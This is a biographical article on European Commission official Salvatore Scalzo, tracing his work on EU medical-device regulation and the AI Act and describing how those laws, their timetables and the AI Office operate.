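# Salvatore Scalzo: career and public record of a European Commission AI policy officer

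## Education and work on medical-device law

Salvatore Scalzo is a European Commission official who worked as a policy and legal officer, first on the EU's medical-device law and then on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He has since moved to the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's other departments. The programme of a July 2023 seminar, Università Magna Graecia di Catanzaro's *La digitalizzazione nel settore dei dispositivi medici* (2023), lists him there as a policy coordinator for public health.

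The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) amend and adopt. The Commission then helps carry them out. Its departments, called Directorates-General (DGs), are divided into directorates and then units. Scalzo's medical-device job was in the Health Technology and Cosmetics unit of DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry. The letterhead of the Commission's *Meeting of the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)* (2018) lists this as Unit D4, in a directorate for consumer, environmental and health technologies.

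A policy and legal officer in such a unit prepares legislation, explains it to governments and companies, and helps apply it, but has no authority to decide on it. The Commission or a committee issues the unit's drafts under its own name, so it is hard to tell how much of a text, if any, a particular officer wrote.

### Education and dates

Scalzo trained in European affairs and law, not in medicine or engineering. He took a master's degree in European Studies, with a law track, at La Sapienza University in Rome in 2007, and the master's "Analysing Europe" at Maastricht University in the Netherlands in 2008. The years come from his short Italian CV, *Curriculum professionale in breve*. A biography from a Brussels course he later taught on lists the same two degrees and describes the Maastricht programme as research-oriented.

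According to that biography, he had been at the Commission for about ten years, had spent six years in DG GROW's medical-device unit, and was by then in the AI unit of DG CNECT, the department for communications networks, content and technology. The biography is undated, so another source is needed to establish when these periods began and ended.

Scalzo's *The EU Medical Device Regulations and Cybersecurity* (2019), his slides for a symposium in Rennes, shows that he was still in DG GROW on 9 April 2019. His *A European strategy on AI* (2021) shows that he was in DG CNECT by 25 March 2021. He therefore changed departments between those dates, and counting back six years puts his arrival in the device unit between spring 2013 and spring 2015. This range fits his CV. He had been in the unit for almost four years when he wrote it, after the EU had passed its new device regulations in spring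 2017, so he cannot have arrived much before the middle of 2013.

The ten-year figure is less useful because it only places his start at the Commission between 2009 and 2013. The biography dates from his time in the AI unit, between April 2019 and July 2023. The Rennes slides date the DG GROW post, not the biography, so they don't justify subtracting ten from 2019. His six years on devices leave about four, and he may have spent some of those in an earlier post that neither the CV nor the biography mentions, rather than on AI.

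The biography's "six years in DG GROW" may not be exact, because the unit changed departments. In October 2014, Selles (2014), in *Unique Device Identification*, still presented it as part of the Commission's health and consumers department. By May 2015 it had joined DG GROW, then newly formed by merger, as Schlemmer (2015), in *Medical Device Expert Group Meeting*, reported for Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify devices. If Scalzo arrived in 2013 or early 2014, he began in the health department and moved with his unit. Six full years inside DG GROW are just possible, but only if he left between late October 2020 and March 2021. The six years are more probably his total time in the unit.

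### The new device regulations

When he arrived, the EU was replacing three directives on medical devices, the oldest from 1990, with two regulations. Unlike a directive, which member states must implement through their own laws, a regulation applies directly. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the MDR, covers medical devices in general, including software with a medical purpose. The other, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostics such as blood tests.

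The Commission adopted both proposals on 26 September 2012, before Scalzo could plausibly have joined the unit, so he worked on the negotiations and what followed, not the original drafts. Scalzo's *The new EU Medical Device Regulations* (2016), slides for a conference in Beijing, gives 15 June 2016 as the date Parliament and Council agreed on the final text. The regulations were formally adopted on 5 April 2017 and published on 5 May, according to his presentation *Update from the European Commission on UDI activities* (2019).

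A count in the Beijing slides gives some idea of what changed in those four years. EU laws often leave details for the Commission to settle later. It can supplement the law through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council may veto, or set out how to apply the law through implementing acts, usually overseen by a committee of member states. The 2012 proposals provided for 32 delegated acts and 50 implementing acts across the two regulations, while the agreed texts had 16 delegated acts and 64 implementing acts. The negotiators had kept the total almost the same but given national governments a more direct role in more of the detail. The biography's statement that Scalzo "dealt with" the negotiations is too vague to credit him with this change or with any single article.

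Scalzo writes in his CV that after the regulations were adopted, he worked on their legal interpretation and implementation, and coordinated the Commission's expert group on medical software, traceability and unique device identification (UDI). A UDI is a code on a device's label and packaging that identifies the exact product, so that a hospital or regulator can trace it, for instance in a recall.

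He also chaired a working group on the same subject at the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators who try to bring their rules closer together. According to his *UDI Application Guide Working Group update* (2018), the working group formed in November 2017 with members from nine jurisdictions, the World Health Organization and two industry associations. It met in Brussels for four days the following February, opening with a workshop for around 170 people. In his *UDI Application Guide Working Group update* (2019), Scalzo reported that a public consultation had drawn about 550 comments and that the guide was ready for final endorsement. He was not the guide's sole author, since one of the industry associations had supplied the preliminary draft.

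### Software and cybersecurity in the Rennes presentation

Medical software was the other half of his portfolio, and the Rennes slides are the fullest account of it under his name. He began with the directives, which still applied in April 2019. Under them, a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does not achieve it mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, which distinguishes it from a medicine. Software can meet that definition by itself. Software with no medical purpose of its own can still come under the rules as an accessory if a device needs it to work or if it assists the device's medical function. Phone apps count as software.

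The MDR keeps this approach and names software in the definition. Whether a product qualifies depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Bergamasco's lecture slides, *New European Regulations, MDR and IVDR*, quote the list of qualifying purposes, which include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, and treatment or alleviation of disease. A step counter could therefore fall outside the law as a fitness product but be covered if its maker sold it for monitoring heart patients. Borderline cases are common enough that the European Commission issued guidance on them in 2012 and updated it in 2016, according to its *Software and apps*. For the new regulations, the Commission refers developers to a successor document, MDCG 2019-11.

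Once software is a device, its maker must show that it meets the law's safety and performance requirements. The procedure for showing this before sale is the conformity assessment, and Scalzo explained that it grows stricter with the device's risk class. For Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer can certify the product alone. For Classes IIa, IIb and III a notified body must check it. This is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated for the task. (The split is slightly too clean. Class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments also need a notified body for those aspects.)

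The EU regulates toys, lifts, machinery and many other goods in the same way as medical devices, under a common model called the New Legislative Framework. The legislation sets essential requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. The manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, with a notified body where the risk requires one, then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. National authorities monitor the market afterwards. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the same model, and an annex to that act lists the product laws it has to fit with. The MDR is on the list, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the listing as part of a wider simplification of device law.

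Two invented apps show what the risk class changes. The first estimates a woman's fertile days from the dates of her periods, to help her conceive. The MDR covers the app because it treats products that support conception as medical devices. Rule 11, the MDR's classification rule for software, puts the app in the residual Class I because it neither informs a diagnosis or treatment nor monitors a bodily process. Its maker must still manage risks, evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. But the maker itself judges whether this work is good enough, signs the declaration of conformity and puts the app on sale.

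The second app ranks treatments for mild eczema, and a doctor chooses among them. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The maker has the same duties as before, but a notified body must also audit the quality system and examine technical documentation before the app can carry the CE mark. The notified body's certificate lasts at most five years, and it carries out surveillance during that time.

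That extra step requires enough notified bodies. Bergamasco counted 33 under the MDR in September 2022, compared with 56 under the main directive it replaced, while the new classification rules were moving much software up from Class I. Under a transition period, an app moved up in this way could stay on sale until May 2024 without a new certificate if its maker had self-certified it before 26 May 2021 and its design and purpose did not change significantly. The EU later extended this to the end of 2028 for makers who applied to a notified body in time.

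The largest part of the Rennes talk concerned security. Scalzo picked out four provisions from Annex I of the MDR, which holds the safety and performance requirements:

- Section 17.1: manufacturers must design software to perform repeatably and reliably, and must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks that arise if a single fault occurs.
- Section 17.2: they must develop it according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, verification, validation and risk management, "including information security".
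- Section 17.4: they must set minimum requirements for the hardware, the network and the IT security needed to run the software as intended, including protection against unauthorised access.
- Section 23.4(ab): they must put those minimum requirements in the instructions for use.

The main directive already required state-of-the-art validation of software, taking into account the life cycle and risk management. The new elements were information security and the duty to specify a safe operating environment and tell the user about it. The manufacturer therefore states what kind of network the device needs, and the hospital has to provide it. None of the four provisions specifies a technique, so a company cannot learn from them whether it has to encrypt stored data or how fast it has to patch a flaw.

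The Commission's expert group on medical software had set up a task force to fill this gap in spring 2018. DG GROW coordinated it with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Its other members came from national authorities, industry and healthcare institutions. The task force first met on 31 May 2018 and expected to need 18 months. Members spent the first five months reviewing existing EU and national rules, discussed the results on 25 October, and started drafting in November. They planned to cover general principles such as shared responsibility, risk management, secure design, minimum IT requirements, and the role of operators other than the manufacturer. Regulators in the IMDRF had begun a parallel project in September 2018, which led to international guidance in March 2020.

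The European guidance, MDCG 2019-16, was due at the end of November 2019, eighteen months after the first meeting, and its first version dates from December. Eurosmart's *Cybersecurity for medical devices* reported that the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities that the Commission chairs, released it on 6 January 2020. The group revised it that July. The introduction to the guidance, which is on the European Commission's health site, starts from the same new Annex I requirements that Scalzo had presented in Rennes.

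Scalzo had told his audience that the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) would apply in full from May 2020. A month before that date, with hospitals and manufacturers occupied by the Covid-19 pandemic, the EU adopted Regulation 2020/561, which postponed full application to 26 May 2021.

It is unclear how much of the guidance is Scalzo's own work. He coordinated the expert group that included the task force, according to his CV, and he presented its plans in public during the drafting. But a committee wrote the guidance, and he may have left the unit for DG CNECT at any time after April 2019, possibly before the committee finished it.

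## His post in the Commission's AI unit and the making of the AI Act

Scalzo's second documented post was in the DG CNECT unit that drafted the AI Act. The OECD's *Salvatore Scalzo*, an undated profile page, gives his title as policy and legal officer in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination Unit. The biography from his Brussels course describes him as working on "the new legal framework on AI". Neither source details his work, but the dates narrow down what he could have worked on. He was in DG CNECT at least four weeks before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and he had left for the Secretariat-General by July 2023, five months before Parliament and Council agreed on the text.

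### The OECD listing

Scalzo's profile lists him under AIGO, the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and agree on common standards. According to the OECD, member governments nominate the working party's delegates, who are mainly national officials in charge of AI policy, and the European Commission also takes part. The working party has no role in making EU law. It compares national AI policies, studies ways of assessing AI risks and helps governments put into practice the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, which are not legally binding.

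The OECD had earlier used the same acronym for a temporary expert group that prepared the principles. It lists Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger as that group's members for the Commission, but not Scalzo, who was still working on medical devices. The working party dates from early 2022, when the OECD gave official status to an informal group on national AI policies. The AIGO label on his profile can't be older than that, but the page itself may be.

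The profile also calls him a "ONE AI Observer". ONE AI is the informal network of experts that advises the OECD on AI. In its terms of reference, the OECD (2024) treats observers and members almost the same, except that members may get priority when a meeting room is short of space. Each expert group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the OECD does not pay participants. Status lasts for one year, is renewable, and usually depends on the participant's job. These terms date from after Scalzo's move to the Secretariat-General, so his own may have differed. The listing is fair evidence that he had some part in the Commission's international work on AI, but it does not show how much he did.

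### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Kilian Gross*, a biography of the unit's head by the data-protection conference CPDP, credits the unit with preparing the proposal. Officials do most of the writing at this stage. They consult companies, governments and the public, estimate the costs and effects of different options, draft the articles and clear the text with other departments. The commissioners, the Commission's political leaders, then adopt it together.

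The act keeps the basic design of that text. It sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses only if the system meets set requirements. Chatbots and programs that generate images or text fall into a lighter tier, where the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved. The act sets no requirements for minimal-risk systems. Wahal (2025), in slides on the act, gives spam filters and AI in video games as examples.

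A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes scoring exams, assessing credit and sorting job applications among the high-risk uses. The developer of a program that ranks job applicants must examine the training data for bias and manage the program's risks for as long as it is on the market. The program must keep automatic logs, be suitably accurate and secure, and let a person oversee and override it. The developer must also write technical documentation and instructions, carry out the conformity assessment, affix the CE mark and register the program in an EU database. An employer who uses the program must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use.

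The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires an independent check. The eczema app described earlier would be high-risk if it used machine learning, because a notified body has to assess it, but the fertility app would not be, because its maker can certify it alone.

Public sources connect Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official since August 2017, most closely with the drafting. European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a conference biography, gives his title as "Team Leader AI Act". It says he co-authored the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which preceded the proposal, and "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. That is a much stronger claim than "working on the new legal framework". But "co-drafted" also means that others helped him, possibly including Scalzo, who wrote a paper on the proposal with him.

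How likely this is depends on when Scalzo arrived. If he came in 2019, he was there for the White Paper, the public consultation and all of the drafting, but if he came in March 2021, the text was nearly finished. His experience with device law would have made him an obvious choice to work on how the act fits with product legislation, but this is a guess. No known source connects him with any particular article or annex.

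### The negotiations, 2021–2023

The Council settled its position on the proposal in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators from both institutions, with the Commission taking part, reached a political agreement in December 2023.

During these talks, Commission officials explain and defend the proposal in Council working groups and parliamentary committees, answer technical questions and suggest compromise wording. They have no vote, but the Council normally needs unanimity to adopt an amendment the Commission opposes. According to Gross's biography, the unit "followed the legislative negotiations until the adoption of the Act". The biography does not name the officers who attended.

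The negotiators doubled the number of banned practices from four to eight. They also let developers show that a system on the list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They required public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems.

The largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The original design sorted systems by use, which suited these models badly because they have no single use. The Council's text of December 2022 contained some rules for general-purpose systems, and Parliament's text of June 2023 added duties for developers of what it called foundation models. The talks that followed produced the final version, which has two tiers.

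Under the first tier, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Under the second tier, providers of the most powerful models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The AI Office supervises both tiers, according to the slide presentation *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026).

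Scalzo was in DG CNECT when these negotiations began, and he may have stayed until after Parliament's vote. But he had left before the two-tier rules took shape, so he can't be credited with them, even as a member of the unit. No known source mentions him taking part in a Council working group, a parliamentary committee or the final talks.

He appears to have helped explain the draft to industry. A photo caption in Medtech Insight's *Europe's 'Regulatory Lasagna'* names him as one of four people in a panel discussion on the draft at a medical-technology conference. His colleague Orssich, by then the unit's head of sector for AI policy, presented the proposal to the EU's judges and court staff in May 2023, according to the programme in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Innovation Days* (2023).

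### Entry into force and the current timetable

Parliament passed the act on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved it on 21 May, as Clinical Trials Arena (2025) reported. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed several of the dates on which they take effect.

It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and two others. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Manis's *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The Council of the EU (2026) recorded that Parliament and the Council voted for it in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timetable is now:

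| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban; duty to mark AI-generated content, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
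| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The ninth ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law by selling a system intended to produce such material. Selling a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it is also illegal if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

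The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards were late. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without one, the developer has to work out alone what "suitable accuracy" means for its product. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many member states were also late setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

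The delay could let some products avoid the high-risk rules altogether, because the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting them. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

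At this third stage, officials write guidance, prepare implementing and delegated acts, and support standards and codes of practice. Scalzo had moved to the Secretariat-General at least a year before the act entered into force, and no known source links him to this work.

### The AI Office

The unit that drafted the act also had to help enforce it. The Commission set up the AI Office in February 2024 and announced its structure on 29 May. It was to start work on 16 June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office is part of DG CNECT, not a separate agency. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission had created it by restructuring the department's Directorate A, with Lucilla Sioli at its head.

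The European Commission's *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024) lists five units in the office: regulation and compliance, AI safety, AI and robotics research, innovation and policy coordination, and AI for societal good. The office also has posts for a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had no head until that December and that the office still had no lead scientific adviser.

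Scalzo's old unit was renamed Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Compliance but kept its code, A2. The OECD profile still gives the former name, which has been out of date since June 2024 at the latest. The unit's work has moved towards enforcement, and the Omnibus extended this by giving the AI Office powers over certain AI systems as well as models. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of how a system works and impose fines. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

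Several officials have since presented the act or taken charge of parts of it. Martin Ulbrich, a senior expert in the unit, explained it to an audience in Brussels in November 2024, according to the agenda in *The AI Act Explained* (Ulbrich, 2024). Elinor Wahal, whose slides supplied the minimal-risk examples above, is a legal and policy officer there. Alex Moltzau, on secondment from the Norwegian government, leads the work on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under official supervision, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. His profile is unusual in naming his part of the work. Official papers give less detail about individual officers. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), for example, list participants by country and institution, so they would not show which officers attended.

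The Catanzaro seminar programme of July 2023 is the latest known source for Scalzo's job. He may still be in the Secretariat-General or may have changed posts again.

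## Publications, teaching and conference appearances

Scalzo's only known academic publication on AI is *The proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act: considerations around some key concepts*, which he wrote with Gabriele Mazzini, the official most closely connected with drafting the AI Act. The paper appeared in Camardi's edited volume *La via europea per l'Intelligenza artificiale* ("The European path to artificial intelligence"). Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) date it to 2023 in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. Going by the title, it deals with the Commission's proposal rather than the law that Parliament and the Council agreed on in December 2023.

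Lewis and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin cite Mazzini and Scalzo's paper only for the point that the act's risk-based approach follows the New Legislative Framework for product safety. They do not give the pair's reasons for that choice or attribute anything to them on general-purpose AI. It is unclear how the two divided the work. EU staff rules require officials to inform their institution before they publish on its work, but doing so does not make a paper a Commission position.

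### Why the EU treats AI as a product

The product-safety model had the practical advantage of already existing. Lewis and colleagues point out that the act benefits from established rules and practices, which the Commission explains in a handbook called the Blue Guide. Another advantage is that standards committees can update the technical detail without reopening the law.

But Lewis and colleagues argue that the act stretches this model in two ways. It protects fundamental rights in addition to health and safety, which EU product law of this kind already protects. It also covers a single technology used in many sectors at once, whereas authorities enforce product law sector by sector.

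The program that ranks job applicants shows why rights fit less easily. Its developer can certify it alone, as with almost all the listed high-risk uses except remote biometric identification. Much therefore depends on the people who write the harmonised standards, and Lewis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they are well placed to judge what is fair to an applicant. Most participants come from large multinational companies, because the work is slow and technical and few charities or small firms can spare the experts. The standards bodies' own guidelines also prohibit them from addressing legal compliance, which leaves rights and ethics to non-binding technical reports.

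Going to court would only partly make up for this. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. A person can rely on a Charter right against a private employer only if it has "direct effect", meaning it is clear, precise and unconditional enough for a court to apply without further legislation. The AI Act's preamble names 17 rights, but by Lewis and colleagues' count, the EU's Court of Justice had considered the direct effect of only four Charter provisions, accepting it for three and refusing it for one. A rejected job applicant could rely on the ban on discrimination, one of the three. Employees could not rely in the same way on their right to information and consultation, although other EU laws, including the AI Act, give them some of that protection.

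The fundamental-rights assessments that the negotiators added address part of this problem, but Lewis and colleagues leave open how much weight the authorities will give them.

General-purpose AI forced a larger change. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), the original framework was built around AI systems in a particular context of use and held the provider mainly accountable. Lawmakers kept that model for high-risk systems and added the two-tier regime for general-purpose models.

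CERRE thinks this has not removed the difficulty, because the chain of companies behind an AI product is already more complex than the act anticipated. One company may train a language model, a second may adapt it for hospitals, and a hospital may then configure it for its own patients. Applying the law requires determining which of them is the provider, which is usually easier for a lift or a toy.

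### The medical-technology panel

The two halves of Scalzo's career overlap in medical devices, and that overlap was the subject of the Brussels panel on which Medtech Insight pictured him. The photo caption names him with Sanziana Negreanu Arboreanu, Erik Vollebregt and Natalie Gladkov at a conference of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association.

The panel probably took place in 2022. Medtech Insight's report is undated, but its article number falls between those of two others from the same publisher, Citeline's *MedTech Forum 2022* and Slawther's *Medtech Industry Says Latest EU AI Act Revisions Insufficient As Questions Remain* (2022). The second came out on 9 December, so the panel was before that date if the publisher numbers its articles in order. Scalzo was most likely still in the AI unit at the time.

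Vollebregt, a founding partner of the Dutch firm Axon Lawyers who specialises in medical technology, told the audience that the AI regulation "still needs some calibrating". He noted that the Commission had based the draft on the legal framework for physical products, and asked whether this was appropriate. Unlike a hip implant, software can change after it has gone on sale, because its developer can retrain it.

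He was also concerned about the number of laws that apply to one device, which he called a "regulatory lasagna". The eczema app from the first section would need to comply with the MDR, data-protection law and, if it used machine learning, the AI Act. Medtech Insight summarised the likely effects as more work for small companies and more pressure on notified bodies, which were already short of capacity.

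The trade associations MedTech Europe and COCIR welcomed amendments to the draft at around the same time but, like Vollebregt, warned that it could still conflict with device law, according to Citeline's *Industry Welcomes Changes To EU AI Act, But Fears Of Overlap Remain*.

No known source records what Scalzo said on the panel. The nearest thing to an official answer is the European Commission's announcement of a workshop on standards, *Exploring the interplay between horizontal and vertical standardisation deliverables*. It dates from late May 2023, since it describes the Commission's request to the standards bodies, adopted on 22 May, as recent, and a reader had commented on it by 31 May. It addresses Vollebregt's first question but is not a reply to him.

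The European Commission explained there that it had asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The standards would be general but could include specifications for a particular sector or use where necessary. On this view, the law can treat an eczema app differently from a lift, because a standard can define what accuracy means for the app.

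This is a reasonable answer to the worry about physical products if the standards exist, but they were late. It doesn't address the problem of overlapping rules. The MDR already requires a device maker to manage risks and run a quality system, and both are among the ten areas. The final act reduces the duplication by letting the maker keep one set of technical documentation for both laws and build the AI checks into its existing procedures. The notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI requirements, so the maker doesn't need a second one. But that body has more to examine and needs staff who understand machine learning, so the concern about capacity remains.

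### The dispute after 2023

Scalzo had left the AI unit by July 2023, and no known source connects him with what followed.

Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Euro Convergence* that representatives of European regulators and health authorities said at a conference in Berlin in May 2024 that the act was compatible with the MDR. At the same session, Leo Hovestadt of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, said he was seeing more and more manufacturers withdraw products from Europe. The two positions don't contradict each other, because a company may be able to obey both laws in principle but be too small to afford the cost.

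Lewis and colleagues report that in Ireland, ten agencies and departments monitor the market under the 20 product laws listed in the act, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. They also found it unclear whether a problem with AI in one of these products would reach the EU level through the existing group of authorities for that sector or through the national AI authority.

By autumn 2025 Vollebregt was still using the lasagna image, but his advice had become practical. The professional association RAPS reported that, at a conference on digital health, he told companies to treat the act as one part of their regulatory strategy and recommended the Blue Guide. *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that other speakers, on a panel in Rotterdam, were more critical. They said that the act placed a significant burden on new products and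 could keep some developers out of the EU market. Some hoped that the Commission's forthcoming Digital Omnibus would help. These forecasts are weak evidence of how large the burden will be, because they come from people who work in or advise the industry and were made before the high-risk rules applied to any device.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm DLA Piper, MedTech Europe supported the postponement and the wider scope for testing products in real conditions before sale, but wanted the rules delayed until 2 August 2029.

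The association also objected to unclear and duplicate concepts, in particular "substantial modification". Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if its developer substantially modifies it, unless the first assessment already covered the change. Device law has its own tests for when a change needs a notified body's approval. The eczema app's maker would have to judge retraining on new patient data under both laws and might get different answers.

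The Commission proposed a more far-reaching solution in December 2025, as part of its plan to simplify medical device law. The proposal would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements only take effect through the rules for that sector.

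The maker of the eczema app would then work mainly with one law. Whether patients kept the same protection would depend on how much of the AI Act the EU then wrote into the device rules. The MDR already requires clinical evidence and risk management, which address much of the concern about safety. It deals less fully with bias in training data and a doctor's ability to override the software, so these protections are most at risk if the device rules do not include them.

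### Teaching and other appearances

Scalzo was scheduled to speak on 25 February 2022 at a webinar on law and power in the age of AI, the closing conference of an EU-funded research project. The programme, Università di Trento's *Diritto e potere nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2022), gives his affiliation as the European Commission but no job title or subject for his talk. It lists Mazzini in the same session, along with Pasquale Stanzione, the head of Italy's data-protection authority, and Luciano Violante, president of the Leonardo foundation. The law professor Carlo Casonato is listed as chair. The programme does not confirm that Scalzo spoke or record what he said.

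Slides show what he presented on medical devices, but the only records of his known appearances at AI events after the Commission published its proposal are programmes and a photograph.

| Date | Event or title | Topic | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Conference in Beijing | New EU device regulations | His slides |
| 2018 and 2019 | International Medical Device Regulators Forum | Guide to device identification, as chair of the working group | His progress reports |
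| 9 April 2019 | Symposium in Rennes | Device law and cybersecurity | His slides |
| 25 March 2021 | *A European strategy on AI* | EU policy on AI | Presentation under his name |
| 25 February 2022 | Webinar, Università di Trento | Law and power in the age of AI | Programme |
| Probably 2022 | MedTech Europe conference, Brussels | Draft AI Act and medical technology | Photo caption in Medtech Insight |
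| July 2023 | Seminar in Catanzaro | Digitalisation of medical devices | Programme |

The 2021 presentation predates the proposal by four weeks, so it cannot show how he explained the published text.

Scalzo has also taught at the Brussels School of Competition. Several of the career details in the first section come from the school's biography of him, which doesn't give the title or dates of his course. The biography was written during his time in the AI unit, so he probably taught about the AI Act, though he could also have drawn on his years with medical software.
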